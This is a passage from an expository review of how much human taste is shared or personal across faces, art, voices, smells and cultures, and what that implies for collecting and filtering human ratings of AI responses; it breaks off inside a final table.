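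Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to everyone's daily life, so people come to value similar features in them, while buildings and paintings leave more room for individual experience. By that reasoning, people should disagree a good deal about AI responses, which are also artifacts. But the order of the categories by agreement isn't fixed, since people in Bignardi and colleagues' twin data agreed more about scenes than about faces.

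The explanation also did badly when Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, tested it on voices. They recorded 22 trained female singers performing the same material in Brazilian Portuguese in five styles: sung as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoken as if to adults or to a baby. Then 62 people rated how much they liked each recording. In predictions registered in advance, the researchers expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist across cultures, less about pop and the least about opera, a specialized technique. They also predicted equal agreement about the two kinds of speech.

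Preferences were highly individual in all five styles. People agreed about lullabies and opera equally, and about pop less. They also agreed more about speech to babies than about speech to adults. So agreement varied even between recordings of the same women performing the same material, and the variation did not follow the distinction between natural and artificial.

The most popular singers also changed from style to style. Agreement between styles was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the singers, and the researchers had set 0.8 as the threshold for high agreement. People might similarly prefer one AI model's bedtime stories but another's business letters, and raters might agree more about one task than about the other.

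### The question and the items change the split

Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that the shared component was larger than the personal one when people judged something they could see directly, such as masculinity, but smaller for trustworthiness, which they had to infer. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) reports a similar contrast, with mostly shared impressions of a face's age and gender but an even split between shared and personal impressions of attractiveness and friendliness. What looks trustworthy also depends on the role. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which a trustworthy babysitter looked quite different from a trustworthy financial adviser.

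The same holds for art. In *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020), 100 students rated three abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter, on 14 scales. They agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales. Agreement was especially low on whether they liked the work. Half of the students were studying art history and knew much more about art than the other half, who were studying psychology, but expertise made no significant difference to agreement. The exact agreement figures mean little because the study used only three works.

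Raters would therefore probably agree more about which of two AI responses is longer or more formal than about which is better, and hiring experts might not change that. A developer could increase agreement by asking only about concrete traits like these, but the answers would no longer show which response people prefer.

The answer format may also matter, but the evidence is weak. The 2023 abstract of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reported that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings on a scale with several points. The abstract of the published version omits this finding and mentions only the type of judgment and the diversity of the faces. Answering yes or no about one face is also a different task from choosing between two, so the finding doesn't show that pairwise choices make raters look more alike than they are.

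The published result about diversity is more useful. The shared component was larger when the faces were more varied, so it should be smaller when developers compare responses from the same model or similar models. But two similar responses may be almost identical, or they may be equally good and written in different styles.

Hehman and colleagues' figures for youthful attractiveness can illustrate the difference. Like the earlier calculation for the faces and paintings in Vienna, this one assumes that people choose whichever item they would have rated higher.

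| | Two raters make the same choice | The same rater repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Faces as rated | 62% | 77% |
| Equally good but different in style (shared component cut to a quarter) | 54% | 73% |
| Almost identical (shared and personal components both cut to a quarter) | 57% | 64% |

In both of the lower rows, two raters agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Raters mostly have settled preferences between different styles, but often pick arbitrarily between near-copies. A developer who discarded both kinds of pair for low agreement would therefore lose a lot of information about taste from the pairs with different styles and very little from the near-copies.

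### Different emphasis or opposite taste

Variance components measure how much people differ, but not in what way. Suppose that raters care about clarity and detail. Response A scores 2 for clarity and 1 for detail, and response B scores 1 and 3. Anna gives clarity three times as much weight as detail, so she values A at 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and B at 3 × 1 + 3 = 6. Ben weights them equally, so he values A at 3 and B at 4. They make opposite choices even though both like clarity and detail. Both would prefer a third response that scored 3 for clarity and 3 for detail.

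Clara likes clarity but finds detail tiresome, so her weights are 1 for clarity and −1 for detail. A is worth 1 to her, B −2 and C 0, so she prefers A to the response that Anna and Ben like best. Anna and Ben differ in emphasis, or reweighting. Clara's taste is a reversal, so a pooled score that rewards detail gives responses credit for something she dislikes.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, asked which of these patterns real people show, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The paper compares four models, each allowing more kinds of difference than the one before:

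- D0 gives everyone the same taste.
- D1 lets people put more or less weight on each quality, but never a negative weight.
- D2 also lets people value the opposite end of a quality.
- D3 adds personal likings for particular items that the qualities can't explain.

The qualities are unnamed. Each model represents every item with eight numbers, either learned from the judgments or derived from features of the images or texts. D1, D2 and D3 also represent each person with four numbers, estimated from a sample of that person's judgments. Higashi trained the models on some people and tested them on others, and 10 to 20 judgments from a new person were enough to predict that person's other judgments better than the average did. If D2 predicts no better than D1, people's tastes may differ only in emphasis.

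The table gives correlations between predicted and actual judgments for three of the samples. The people in the first row arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. The people in the other two rows rated artworks, and the models had 100 ratings from each new person.

| | D0 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1,682 people | 0.299 | 0.338 | 0.341 |
| Artworks, 551 people | 0.432 | 0.554 | 0.575 |
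| Some of the same artworks, 129 students | 0.473 | 0.501 | 0.508 |

For faces, letting people differ in emphasis (D1) improved predictions a little, and also allowing reversal (D2) added practically nothing. Two other face datasets showed a small advantage for D2 that Higashi can't yet interpret. D3 never improved predictions for faces the model had not seen, and Higashi didn't train it on art. For art, D1 improved predictions far more than it did for faces, and D2 added a smaller gain.

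Higashi also estimated each rater's weights directly from that person's ratings, because a reversal can be missed when the qualities come from the model itself. Of 2,501 people who rated faces for attractiveness, only 1.6% had weights that opposed the average overall. In another dataset, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, none did. In the larger art sample, 9.6% did.

Most of the variation between the art raters (64%) lay along a single line, from a taste for figurative art to a taste for abstract art. The average rater leaned towards figurative art, while 28% leaned towards abstract art. That 28% belonged to one continuous spread of tastes rather than a separate group. The raters' positions had a single peak, only 0.62 standard deviations from the neutral point, and a bell curve centred on that peak would put about 27% of people on the abstract side. The 9.6% were the raters furthest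 towards the abstract end. In simulations, raters spread out along the line reproduced the pattern in the art data, but a population in which a distinct 10% had reversed tastes did not.

If people's liking for long or chatty AI responses varies in the same way, most users might like some extra detail, with a smooth range from those who want a lot to those who want none. Developers would then be unlikely to find two distinct types of user.

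The 28% does not apply to art in general. The third row of the table comes from 129 university students in Japan and China who rated 2,345 of the same artworks. They showed almost no tail, with only 3.1% having weights that opposed the average, compared with 9.6% in the first sample. The smaller number of students doesn't explain this, because D1 kept most of its gain when Higashi cut the first sample to the same size. The two samples differed in culture, recruitment, age and rating scale, and Higashi says the data can't show which of these mattered.

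The students also rated fashion and landscapes, and those with reversed tastes in art were no more likely to have reversed tastes in the other two. But how closely a person followed the majority carried over somewhat. So a few contrarian choices on one kind of task would not justify treating a rater as contrarian on every other kind.

Personal characteristics had little relation to taste. In the larger art sample, the four numbers describing each person predicted a preference for abstract art very well but did not predict the person's age, sex or interest in art. This fits earlier research by Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, who found that race and gender do not predict personal preferences in faces. The role of age is less clear, because in their 2024 paper it was the best predictor of the personal part of face judgments.

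Higashi lists several limits. The study reanalyzes existing data without a preregistered plan. Higashi formulated the four models after analyzing the first dataset and interpreted the art results after seeing them. Evidence beyond faces is limited. In one of the two photograph datasets, 29% of raters fell on the opposite side of the main line, preferring still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people liked, but in the other dataset, D2 had hardly any advantage. No dataset has the same people rating both faces and art, so the difference between the face and art results could partly reflect differences between groups of raters.

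The only text dataset among the ten, 150 jokes rated by 11,067 people, is the closest to AI responses. People agreed less about the jokes than about anything else in the study, yet allowing reversal improved the predictions by less than 0.01. Low agreement about a piece of writing therefore doesn't necessarily mean people want opposite things from it, though one set of jokes is weak evidence about stories, advice or explanations.

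## Comparisons of taste across cultures

Ratings of faces and paintings by young women in Vienna could not show how much taste varies by culture. Smell researchers have compared people from very different cultures, including rainforest hunter-gatherers and office workers in Mexico City.

### Ten smells in nine cultures

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, asked 225 people from nine non-Western cultures to rank ten smells from most to least pleasant. Seven of the groups were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, foragers or farmers in Southeast Asia and Latin America, and the other two were city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each smell was a single kind of molecule in a pen-like dispenser, such as vanillin, the main scent of vanilla, or isovaleric acid, which smells sour and sweaty. Participants lined up the pens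 in order of preference because rating scales are unfamiliar in some of these communities.

Everyone used each of the ten ranks once, so the rater and group terms are zero, as they are with choices. Differences between the smells explained 41% of the variance. Differences between cultures in how they ranked particular smells (the group×item term) explained 6%. The remaining 54% came from differences between people in the same culture (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

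Arshamian and colleagues ran two checks on their estimate that culture explains 6% of the variance. First, they simulated cultures with different tastes by swapping the smell labels, using the same swaps for everyone in a culture but different swaps for each culture. Culture then explained 41% of the variance, so the method would have detected a strong cultural effect. Next, they randomly reassigned people to cultures. Culture still appeared to explain 2%, because the averages of small groups differ a little by chance. The real effect is therefore probably closer to 4% than to 6%.

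They compared people's rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of smells that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.32 for two people from the same culture and 0.28 for two people from different cultures. This means that two people from the same culture agree on which of two smells is nicer about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for people from different cultures.

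The average rankings of the nine cultures were much more alike, with a mean correlation of 0.82. The researchers also trained a computer model to predict New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other smells from their chemical structure. In every culture, including in the rainforest, its predictions for the ten test smells matched people's rankings better than a random person's ranking from the same culture did. The model had an advantage because it predicts an average, while a single person's ranking contains both quirks and mistakes. But its success still shows that average taste in New York carries over to other cultures. The data cannot show whether people are born with these preferences or learn them from experiences that all cultures share.

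The few cultural differences were mostly specific to individual cultures. A person's culture explained 5.6% of the variance in how people ranked smells, compared with 2.1% for continent and 1.5% for way of life. The Maniq of southern Thailand agreed little with other cultures, but they agreed just as little with one another, so they did not share a different taste. A task with pictures showed that they understood how to rank things. The researchers suspected that humid weather had spoiled some of the smells at that site.

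The size of the shared component depends on the choice of items, as it did with the faces and paintings in Vienna. The researchers deliberately picked ten items whose ratings by New Yorkers ranged from unpleasant to pleasant, and the set varied more in pleasantness than 99.8% of random sets of ten would.

### Taste and noise in the remaining 54%

In the paper's summary, the researchers attribute the 54% to "individual variability or personal taste", but in their analysis they define it as a mixture of individual preference and noise, such as a person perceiving the same smell differently from one sniff to the next. They try to separate the two in a supplementary figure, although each participant ranked the smells for pleasantness only once.

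*A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* gives a rough idea of how much of the 54% is stable. In that study, 60 people rated the pleasantness of six smells twice, about a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.81. If the rankings in the nine cultures were equally repeatable, about 81% of their variance would be stable and the other 19% would be noise. Subtracting the 41% for the smells and the 6% for culture from the stable part would leave 34% for personal taste. The beholder index would then be 34 / (34 + 41), or 0.45, a little below the roughly 0.5 that Hönekopp found for faces.

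This probably overestimates personal taste. Some people rate everything highly both times, which raises the correlation between the two sets of ratings but can't affect rankings. People ranking smells in a forest camp may also be less consistent than people rating them in a repeatability study.

### Three larger studies

Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, found culture to be more important. They had 582 people rate 15 smells, including coffee, leather and onion. The participants were Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Tsimane' farmers and foragers in the Amazon, Yali farmers in the highlands of New Guinea, Poles and Malaysians. The smell being rated explained 14% of the variance in ratings, and the rater's population explained 7%.

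That 7% and Arshamian and colleagues' 6% measure different things, although the figures are similar and later researchers have cited them together. The 7% is the group term, which reflects that Poles rated smells in general higher than the Hadza did. A statistical model that also let each population have its own preferences for particular smells explained 28%. Subtracting the shared component's 14% and the group term's 7% leaves about 7% for the cultural component, which is half as large as the shared component here, compared with about a seventh as large in the ranking study.

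The Yali liked onion much more than any other group did, and their preferences did not correlate significantly with those of any other group. The Tsimane' liked leather but disliked coffee. Familiarity was the best predictor of liking, explaining 37% of the variance among the four populations that rated familiarity. So part of the cultural component may come from what people have smelled before. But people may also be more inclined to say they know a smell if they like it.

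*Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) reports how participants in cities in 16 countries rated eight smells on 12 scales, such as pleasant, intense, edible and medicinal. Each person's profile shows how far their ratings on each scale were above or below everyone else's, averaged over the smells. Region explained 9.6% of the variation in these profiles, age 1.1% and gender 0.3%. Region explained 17% of the variation for intensity and 8% for pleasantness.

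Averaging over the smells removes information about which ones a person preferred, so the 8% for pleasantness again shows only that people in some regions rate everything as more pleasant. A second kind of profile recorded how different each pair of smells seemed to a person, and region explained 8.2% of the variation in these profiles. They don't show which smells people preferred either, because two people can find banana and clove equally different but disagree about which is nicer. Participants rated each smell once, and Drnovsek and colleagues warn that some of the effect may be due to people agreeing with one another more in some regions than in others.

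The newest of these studies, *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2026), compares 394 people from four cultures, the Hadza, Pakistanis, Scots and the Dani, who farm in the highlands of New Guinea. The groups' average rankings of 11 smells were similar, with a mean correlation of 0.79 between cultures, but their ratings differed substantially. Fish ranked last in all four groups, but its average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was 14 among Pakistanis and 48.5 among the Hadza.

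Almost all the Hadza participants either liked or disliked the smell of fish, although their average rating was near the middle of the scale. They could answer that they disliked the smell (0), were not sure (50) or liked it (100). Their ratings had a standard deviation of 47.9, which is only possible if almost everyone chose one of the extremes. Together with the mean, this implies that about 44% liked the smell and 47% disliked it. Kowal and colleagues speculate that some participants lived nearer to a lake and ate more fish. Participants from the other cultures had five possible answers, so the three-answer scale may have made the Hadza look more divided.

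Kowal and colleagues tested people aged 3 to 81 and found no evidence that young children agree with one another more than adults do. We might expect them to if culture gradually shaped people's taste, but perhaps children pick up their family's preferences early.

| Study | Share of variance | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Arshamian and colleagues | 6%, of which about 2% is chance | Cultures ranking particular smells differently |
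| Sorokowski and colleagues | 7% | Populations rating all smells higher or lower |
| Sorokowski and colleagues | About 7%, by subtraction | Populations liking particular smells more or less |
| Drnovsek and colleagues | 8% | Regions rating all smells as more or less pleasant |

Only the first and third rows could affect which of two smells people choose.

### Values, and how small shares move averages

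Smell may be unusual in how little culture affects people's preferences. Arshamian and colleagues cite an estimate that culture accounts for up to 50% of the variance in judgments of facial attractiveness. Culture might also matter more for questions about religion, politics or family, which people often ask chatbots.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three survey datasets that measured values in different ways. The first covered about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second a similar number of people in 19 European countries, and the third about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims about how much culture shapes values. But people can rank their values in the same order and still disagree about a particular case.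 For example, two people who both put family above wealth may give a friend opposite advice about moving abroad for work.

Even when differences between countries account for a small share of the variance in taste, what the majority wants can differ greatly from country to country. Suppose that liking for formal AI responses follows a bell curve, and that half of all people worldwide prefer the formal response to a casual one. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, country averages have a standard deviation of √0.10, or 0.32, and people within a country have a standard deviation of √0.90, or 0.95. In a country whose average is one standard deviation (0.32) above the world average, the typical person leans formal by 0.32 / 0.95, or a third of the within-country standard deviation, so about 63% of people there will prefer the formal response.

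| Share of variation between countries | Prefer formal, country one SD above average | Prefer formal, country one SD below average |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 58% | 42% |
| 10% | 63% | 37% |
| 20% | 69% | 31% |

Even at 4%, the two countries have opposite majorities. A developer who hired raters only in the second country would train a reward model to favor casual responses, which most people in the first country do not prefer.

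Yet nationality is a weak guide to any one person's preferences. If the cultural share were 10%, knowing which of the two countries a user came from would let someone guess that user's preference correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Differences between countries can still be highly significant when most of the variation lies within them, because with 1,000 people from each country, the gap between the two averages would be about 15 times its standard error. Cross-country data on AI responses themselves would be needed to tell whether their cultural share is nearer to 4% or 20%.

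### Cultural consensus theory

All the studies described so far defined groups by nationality or community. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder published in 1986, instead uses people's answers to determine whether they share a set of beliefs at all. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare it to working out the answer key to a test while also grading the people who took it.

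The first step is to measure how closely each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions. Suppose Dora and Emil's answers correlate at 0.72, Dora and Farah's at 0.45, and Emil and Farah's at 0.40. If they agree only because all three share an answer key, each correlation is the product of two people's closeness to that key. Dora's closeness is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40), or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Emil and 0.5 for Farah.

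A single key can nearly always fit three people. With 50 people there are 1,225 correlations and only 50 numbers to explain them, so the assumption of a single key can fail. Researchers test it by breaking the table of correlations into factors, which are patterns of agreement. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, researchers conclude that there is one consensus. Two camps with different keys would produce a second large factor, because people would agree within their own camp but not with the other.

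Each person's weight on the first factor is called a competence score. The last step estimates the consensus answers by averaging everyone's responses, giving more weight to people with higher scores. For questions of fact, such as which local plants are poisonous, the scores can identify the people who know most, but for questions of taste, a high score means only that a person's answers are close to the majority's. A person with settled but unusual preferences gets a low score, just as such a rater gets a low β in a reward model.

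Passing the test doesn't show that most taste is shared, and neither does a high alpha. If 47 women all correlated at 0.20 with one another, roughly as the people who rated paintings in Vienna did, the first eigenvalue would be 10.2 and all the others 0.8. These data would easily pass the test for a single consensus, although taste in those paintings was mostly personal. The test detects groups with different tastes, but it can miss individual differences that don't follow a shared pattern.

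Newer versions of the theory allow for several cultures. In the version that Gürkan and Suchow build on, each person belongs to exactly one culture, and each culture has its own answer key. A person's response is the answer in the key plus an error, which is larger for difficult questions and for less competent people. The model then adjusts for habits such as using only the middle of the scale. Gürkan and Suchow estimate the number of cultures from the data and link the answer keys to neural networks' descriptions of the items, so the model can predict answers about items nobody has rated.

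The analysis covered 40 datasets, including judgments of faces, jokes, risks, leaders and healthy food. The best fit for every dataset had more than one culture, and the average was almost five. In 23 datasets, at least half the respondents belonged to one culture. The largest majorities were mostly in judgments of visible features such as skin color, while respondents split into eight cultures when judging trustworthiness and 12 when judging jokes.

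Allowing several cultures improved predictions only modestly, raising the average share of variance explained in ratings of new items from 33% to 41%. For jokes, the share stayed at 27%, so dividing people into 12 cultures did not help predict which new jokes they would find funny. The model also has no term for a stable personal preference, so it must treat one as error or assign the person to another culture. A continuous range of tastes, like the one Higashi found between figurative and abstract art, could therefore appear as several separate groups.

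### Language models as members of a culture

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the theory to compare language models with people who answered the World Values Survey. They chose five ethnically mixed countries, such as Peru and the United States, and five that are more homogeneous, such as Japan and Greece. They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six wordings of the request, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The models, which include GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

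They then estimated one consensus for the people and another for the models. The table shows how often the two consensus answers matched. It also shows how much more of the agreement table the first factor explained for models than for people, where a positive number means the models agreed more with one another.

| Topic | Matching answers, mixed / homogeneous countries | Difference in first factor, mixed / homogeneous countries |
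|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +23 / +12 points |
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +17 / +18 points |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20 / +15 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −3 / −31 points |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the majority's answers but overstated how many people would give them. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their answers often differed from people's. The models' answers were more uniform than people's on 10 of the 12 topics in the mixed countries and on 8 in the homogeneous ones.

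The matching figures are not comparable across topics, because the corruption questions had four possible answers and the science questions had ten, which makes an exact match harder on the science questions. Some of the "happiness" questions are about whether a family has gone without food or medicine, which depends more on people's circumstances than on their culture. Some of the unanimity is also unsurprising, because half of the models were versions of Qwen, and giving the same model six wordings of one request is not equivalent to asking six independent people.

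The competence scores also have a flaw. Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign of a person's weight on the first factor, so someone who consistently gave the opposite of the majority's answers would score as highly competent. This matters little if nobody has reversed views, but if some people do, the scores hide them. The comparison of unanimity, which doesn't use these scores, suggests that a developer who used models like these in place of raters from a particular country would usually collect data with less disagreement than the country has.

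## Repeated ratings of AI output by the same people

In datasets of AI output, the same person seldom rates the same item twice, so researchers often measure a rater's consistency using repeats that were included by accident. A few researchers have collected repeats on purpose, but on a much smaller scale than the Vienna study of faces and paintings.

### Self-agreement in labeling

The problem predates chatbots, since developers have long paid people to label text, for example by marking online comments as toxic, and have usually checked only whether different people agree. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should also check whether each person gives the same text the same label when asked again. Hate speech is an obvious case because the labels depend on people's emotional and moral reactions, as Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023)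 note in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimate how often a person's label differs from their primary label, the one they would give most often if they labeled the same item many times. They could measure this directly in some datasets, because the developers had repeated some questions to check whether labelers were paying attention.

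The ten chatbot users repeated 68% of their choices after three days. That is the expected rate if each choice matches a person's usual one with probability 0.8, because two of her choices would then match each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Suppose that 30% of a crowd with the same consistency picks response B. If s is the share who usually prefer B, then 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.30, so s is about 17%. More than half of the votes for B would come from people who usually prefer A, but a real minority still prefers B.

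For toxic comments, much disagreement remained after this kind of correction. Classifiers had scored 0.95 against the combined labels (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but Gordon and colleagues found that even a classifier that always matched the combined label would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which models labels with variance components, also traces most of the disagreement in its case study to stable differences between annotators.

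How consistent a person's ratings appear also depends on how fine the scale is. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator labeled images by how much cloud hid the view, then relabeled 232 of them three months later and changed 54% of the exact labels. But when the labels were grouped into good and poor visibility, 89% of the images that got a visibility label both times stayed in the same group.

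People can also judge AI responses fairly consistently on at least some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were from 1 to 5, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and scores changed by a third of a point on average. They agreed with one another less about similarity of meaning than of form, but repeated their own scores about equally often for both (19 of 24 times for meaning and 18 for form). Stable personal differences would produce this pattern, but 24 repeats are very few, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than which response was better.

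### Four kinds of response

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning, questions whether raters always have a preference to report. It draws on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. He found low correlations on several issues, which suggested that many people had no settled opinion and answered anyway.

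Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses in their own conversations. In each example, one person scored the same response differently on different occasions.

| Type | What the rater is doing | Example | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference, because the task requires an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
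| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task or the response | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, which may not be fully settled | Agreement with a remark that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

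The unstable component of ratings includes non-attitudes and constructed preferences that change from one occasion to the next. But repeated ratings can't expose every problem. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", will give consistent scores, and a variance model will treat her interpretation as personal taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

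### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

To find out how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the scales of about 100 points that both datasets use. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

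Neither figure shows how often people change their minds about the same item. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The other 71 pairs had different responses, and a person may well like one more than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many identical responses people scored consistently, so the 44 can't be converted into a rate.

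An appendix gives a very different rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity threshold. PRISM participants scored several models' responses to the same opening prompt, so many of these pairs are probably different answers to one question. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs and its average gap of 23.7 points both seem to come from this larger set. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, as in the smaller set, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce that gap.

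Another problem with the PluriHarms figure is that it includes cases that are consistent under the researchers' own classification. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected people to find one prompt worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. The 35.7% counts every gap of 15 points or more in all seven pairs, which gives 240 cases. In about 106 of them, the rater had scored the prompt the researchers expected to be worse more than 15 points higher.

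The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. People's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. The average scores for the two reactor prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Either the wording swayed raters as a group, an effect that pooling their ratings would not cancel out, or they saw a real difference that the researcher who matched the prompts had missed.

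Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which someone gave an identical response different scores, and classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. The 57% is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 pairs in the search. The greeting probably accounts for three of the 25, because three different scores make three pairs.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment, and they acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. They classed all 18 inconsistencies over generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and see this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But the pattern partly follows from their method, because they called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about its content. Someone could also have a preference about a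 greeting. PRISM participants saw several models' opening responses together, so the same person might score a greeting high beside a worse reply and low beside a warmer one.

A person's score for a response can also change without changing which response she chooses. If she scores a response 87 one day and 54 on another, she would choose it both times over one she scores 40.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

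Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, based on how much a person's scores vary across prompts on the same theme. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, the researchers divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts picked at random from all those the person had scored. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

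A rater can have a high ratio, and so look inconsistent, even if she would repeat every score exactly. Suppose a theme includes two mild prompts and three serious ones. A rater who scores all five at 95 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives the mild prompts 20 and the serious ones 90 looks inconsistent. People who condemn a whole topic therefore appear more consistent than people who distinguish between requests. In the researchers' model, differences between themes explain about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between raters explain about 11%.

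This may be one reason the raters who counted as consistent were also stricter. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by about half of that 13.2-point gap, although the abstract gives the full gap as the effect of filtering.

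The 18.6% also looks too high. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). Those percentages add up to 18.6%. If that is where the figure comes from, removing the inconsistent half changes only about one verdict in nine. Removing a random half would probably change some borderline verdicts too, and the paper doesn't give that comparison.

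Even one verdict in nine is a lot for a developer who sees filtering as routine cleaning. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistent raters as biased towards permissive judgments, but the data don't show that the stricter half is right. A developer who applied this filter would adopt the stricter half's standard of harm. Filtering by true repeats would be fairer to people who make fine distinctions, but it could still change the standard if people who are torn about a topic also tend to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

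*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a more selective filter, a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining raters' labels. But a method that relies on background will probably be less useful for keeping disagreements that come from personal taste, which Higashi found had little relation to people's age or sex.

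### Objections and replies

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better statistics could handle the problem, for instance by giving each rater and each item its own parameters. They agree that such models are available, but argue that the four types of response need different treatment. Developers should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, change how they ask about constructed preferences, fix the task that produced an artifact, and train on genuine preferences. They can't tell which of these to do from a single measure of noise. Another objection is that inconsistencies average out over a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies follow the wording or the topic, and so can push many ratings in the same direction.

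Raters' inattention may also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. The variation with content is not very strong evidence against inattention, because a bored rater might stop reading carefully when the content is a routine greeting.

They also answer the objection that repeats cost too much. Their cheapest scheme repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first judgment and the repeat. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 of 10,000 items at 50 cents per judgment, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would show how consistent each rater is, but not how much the raters' tastes differ, because only one rater judges each item.

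Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks that computers can check, although they expect ratings to remain important for safety and personalization. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real training data, or how much they affect the finished models.

### Variance components for AI output

Sadab and Sakhawat are among the few researchers to have divided ratings of AI output into variance components. Their three raters scored eight models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences. The table gives the results, with the remaining 8.1% calculated by subtraction. The last column shows which components could affect a rater's choice between two summaries of the same sentence.

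| Source of variation | Share | Could affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | No |
| Sentence | 7.3% | No |
| Sentence×rater | 22.9% | No |
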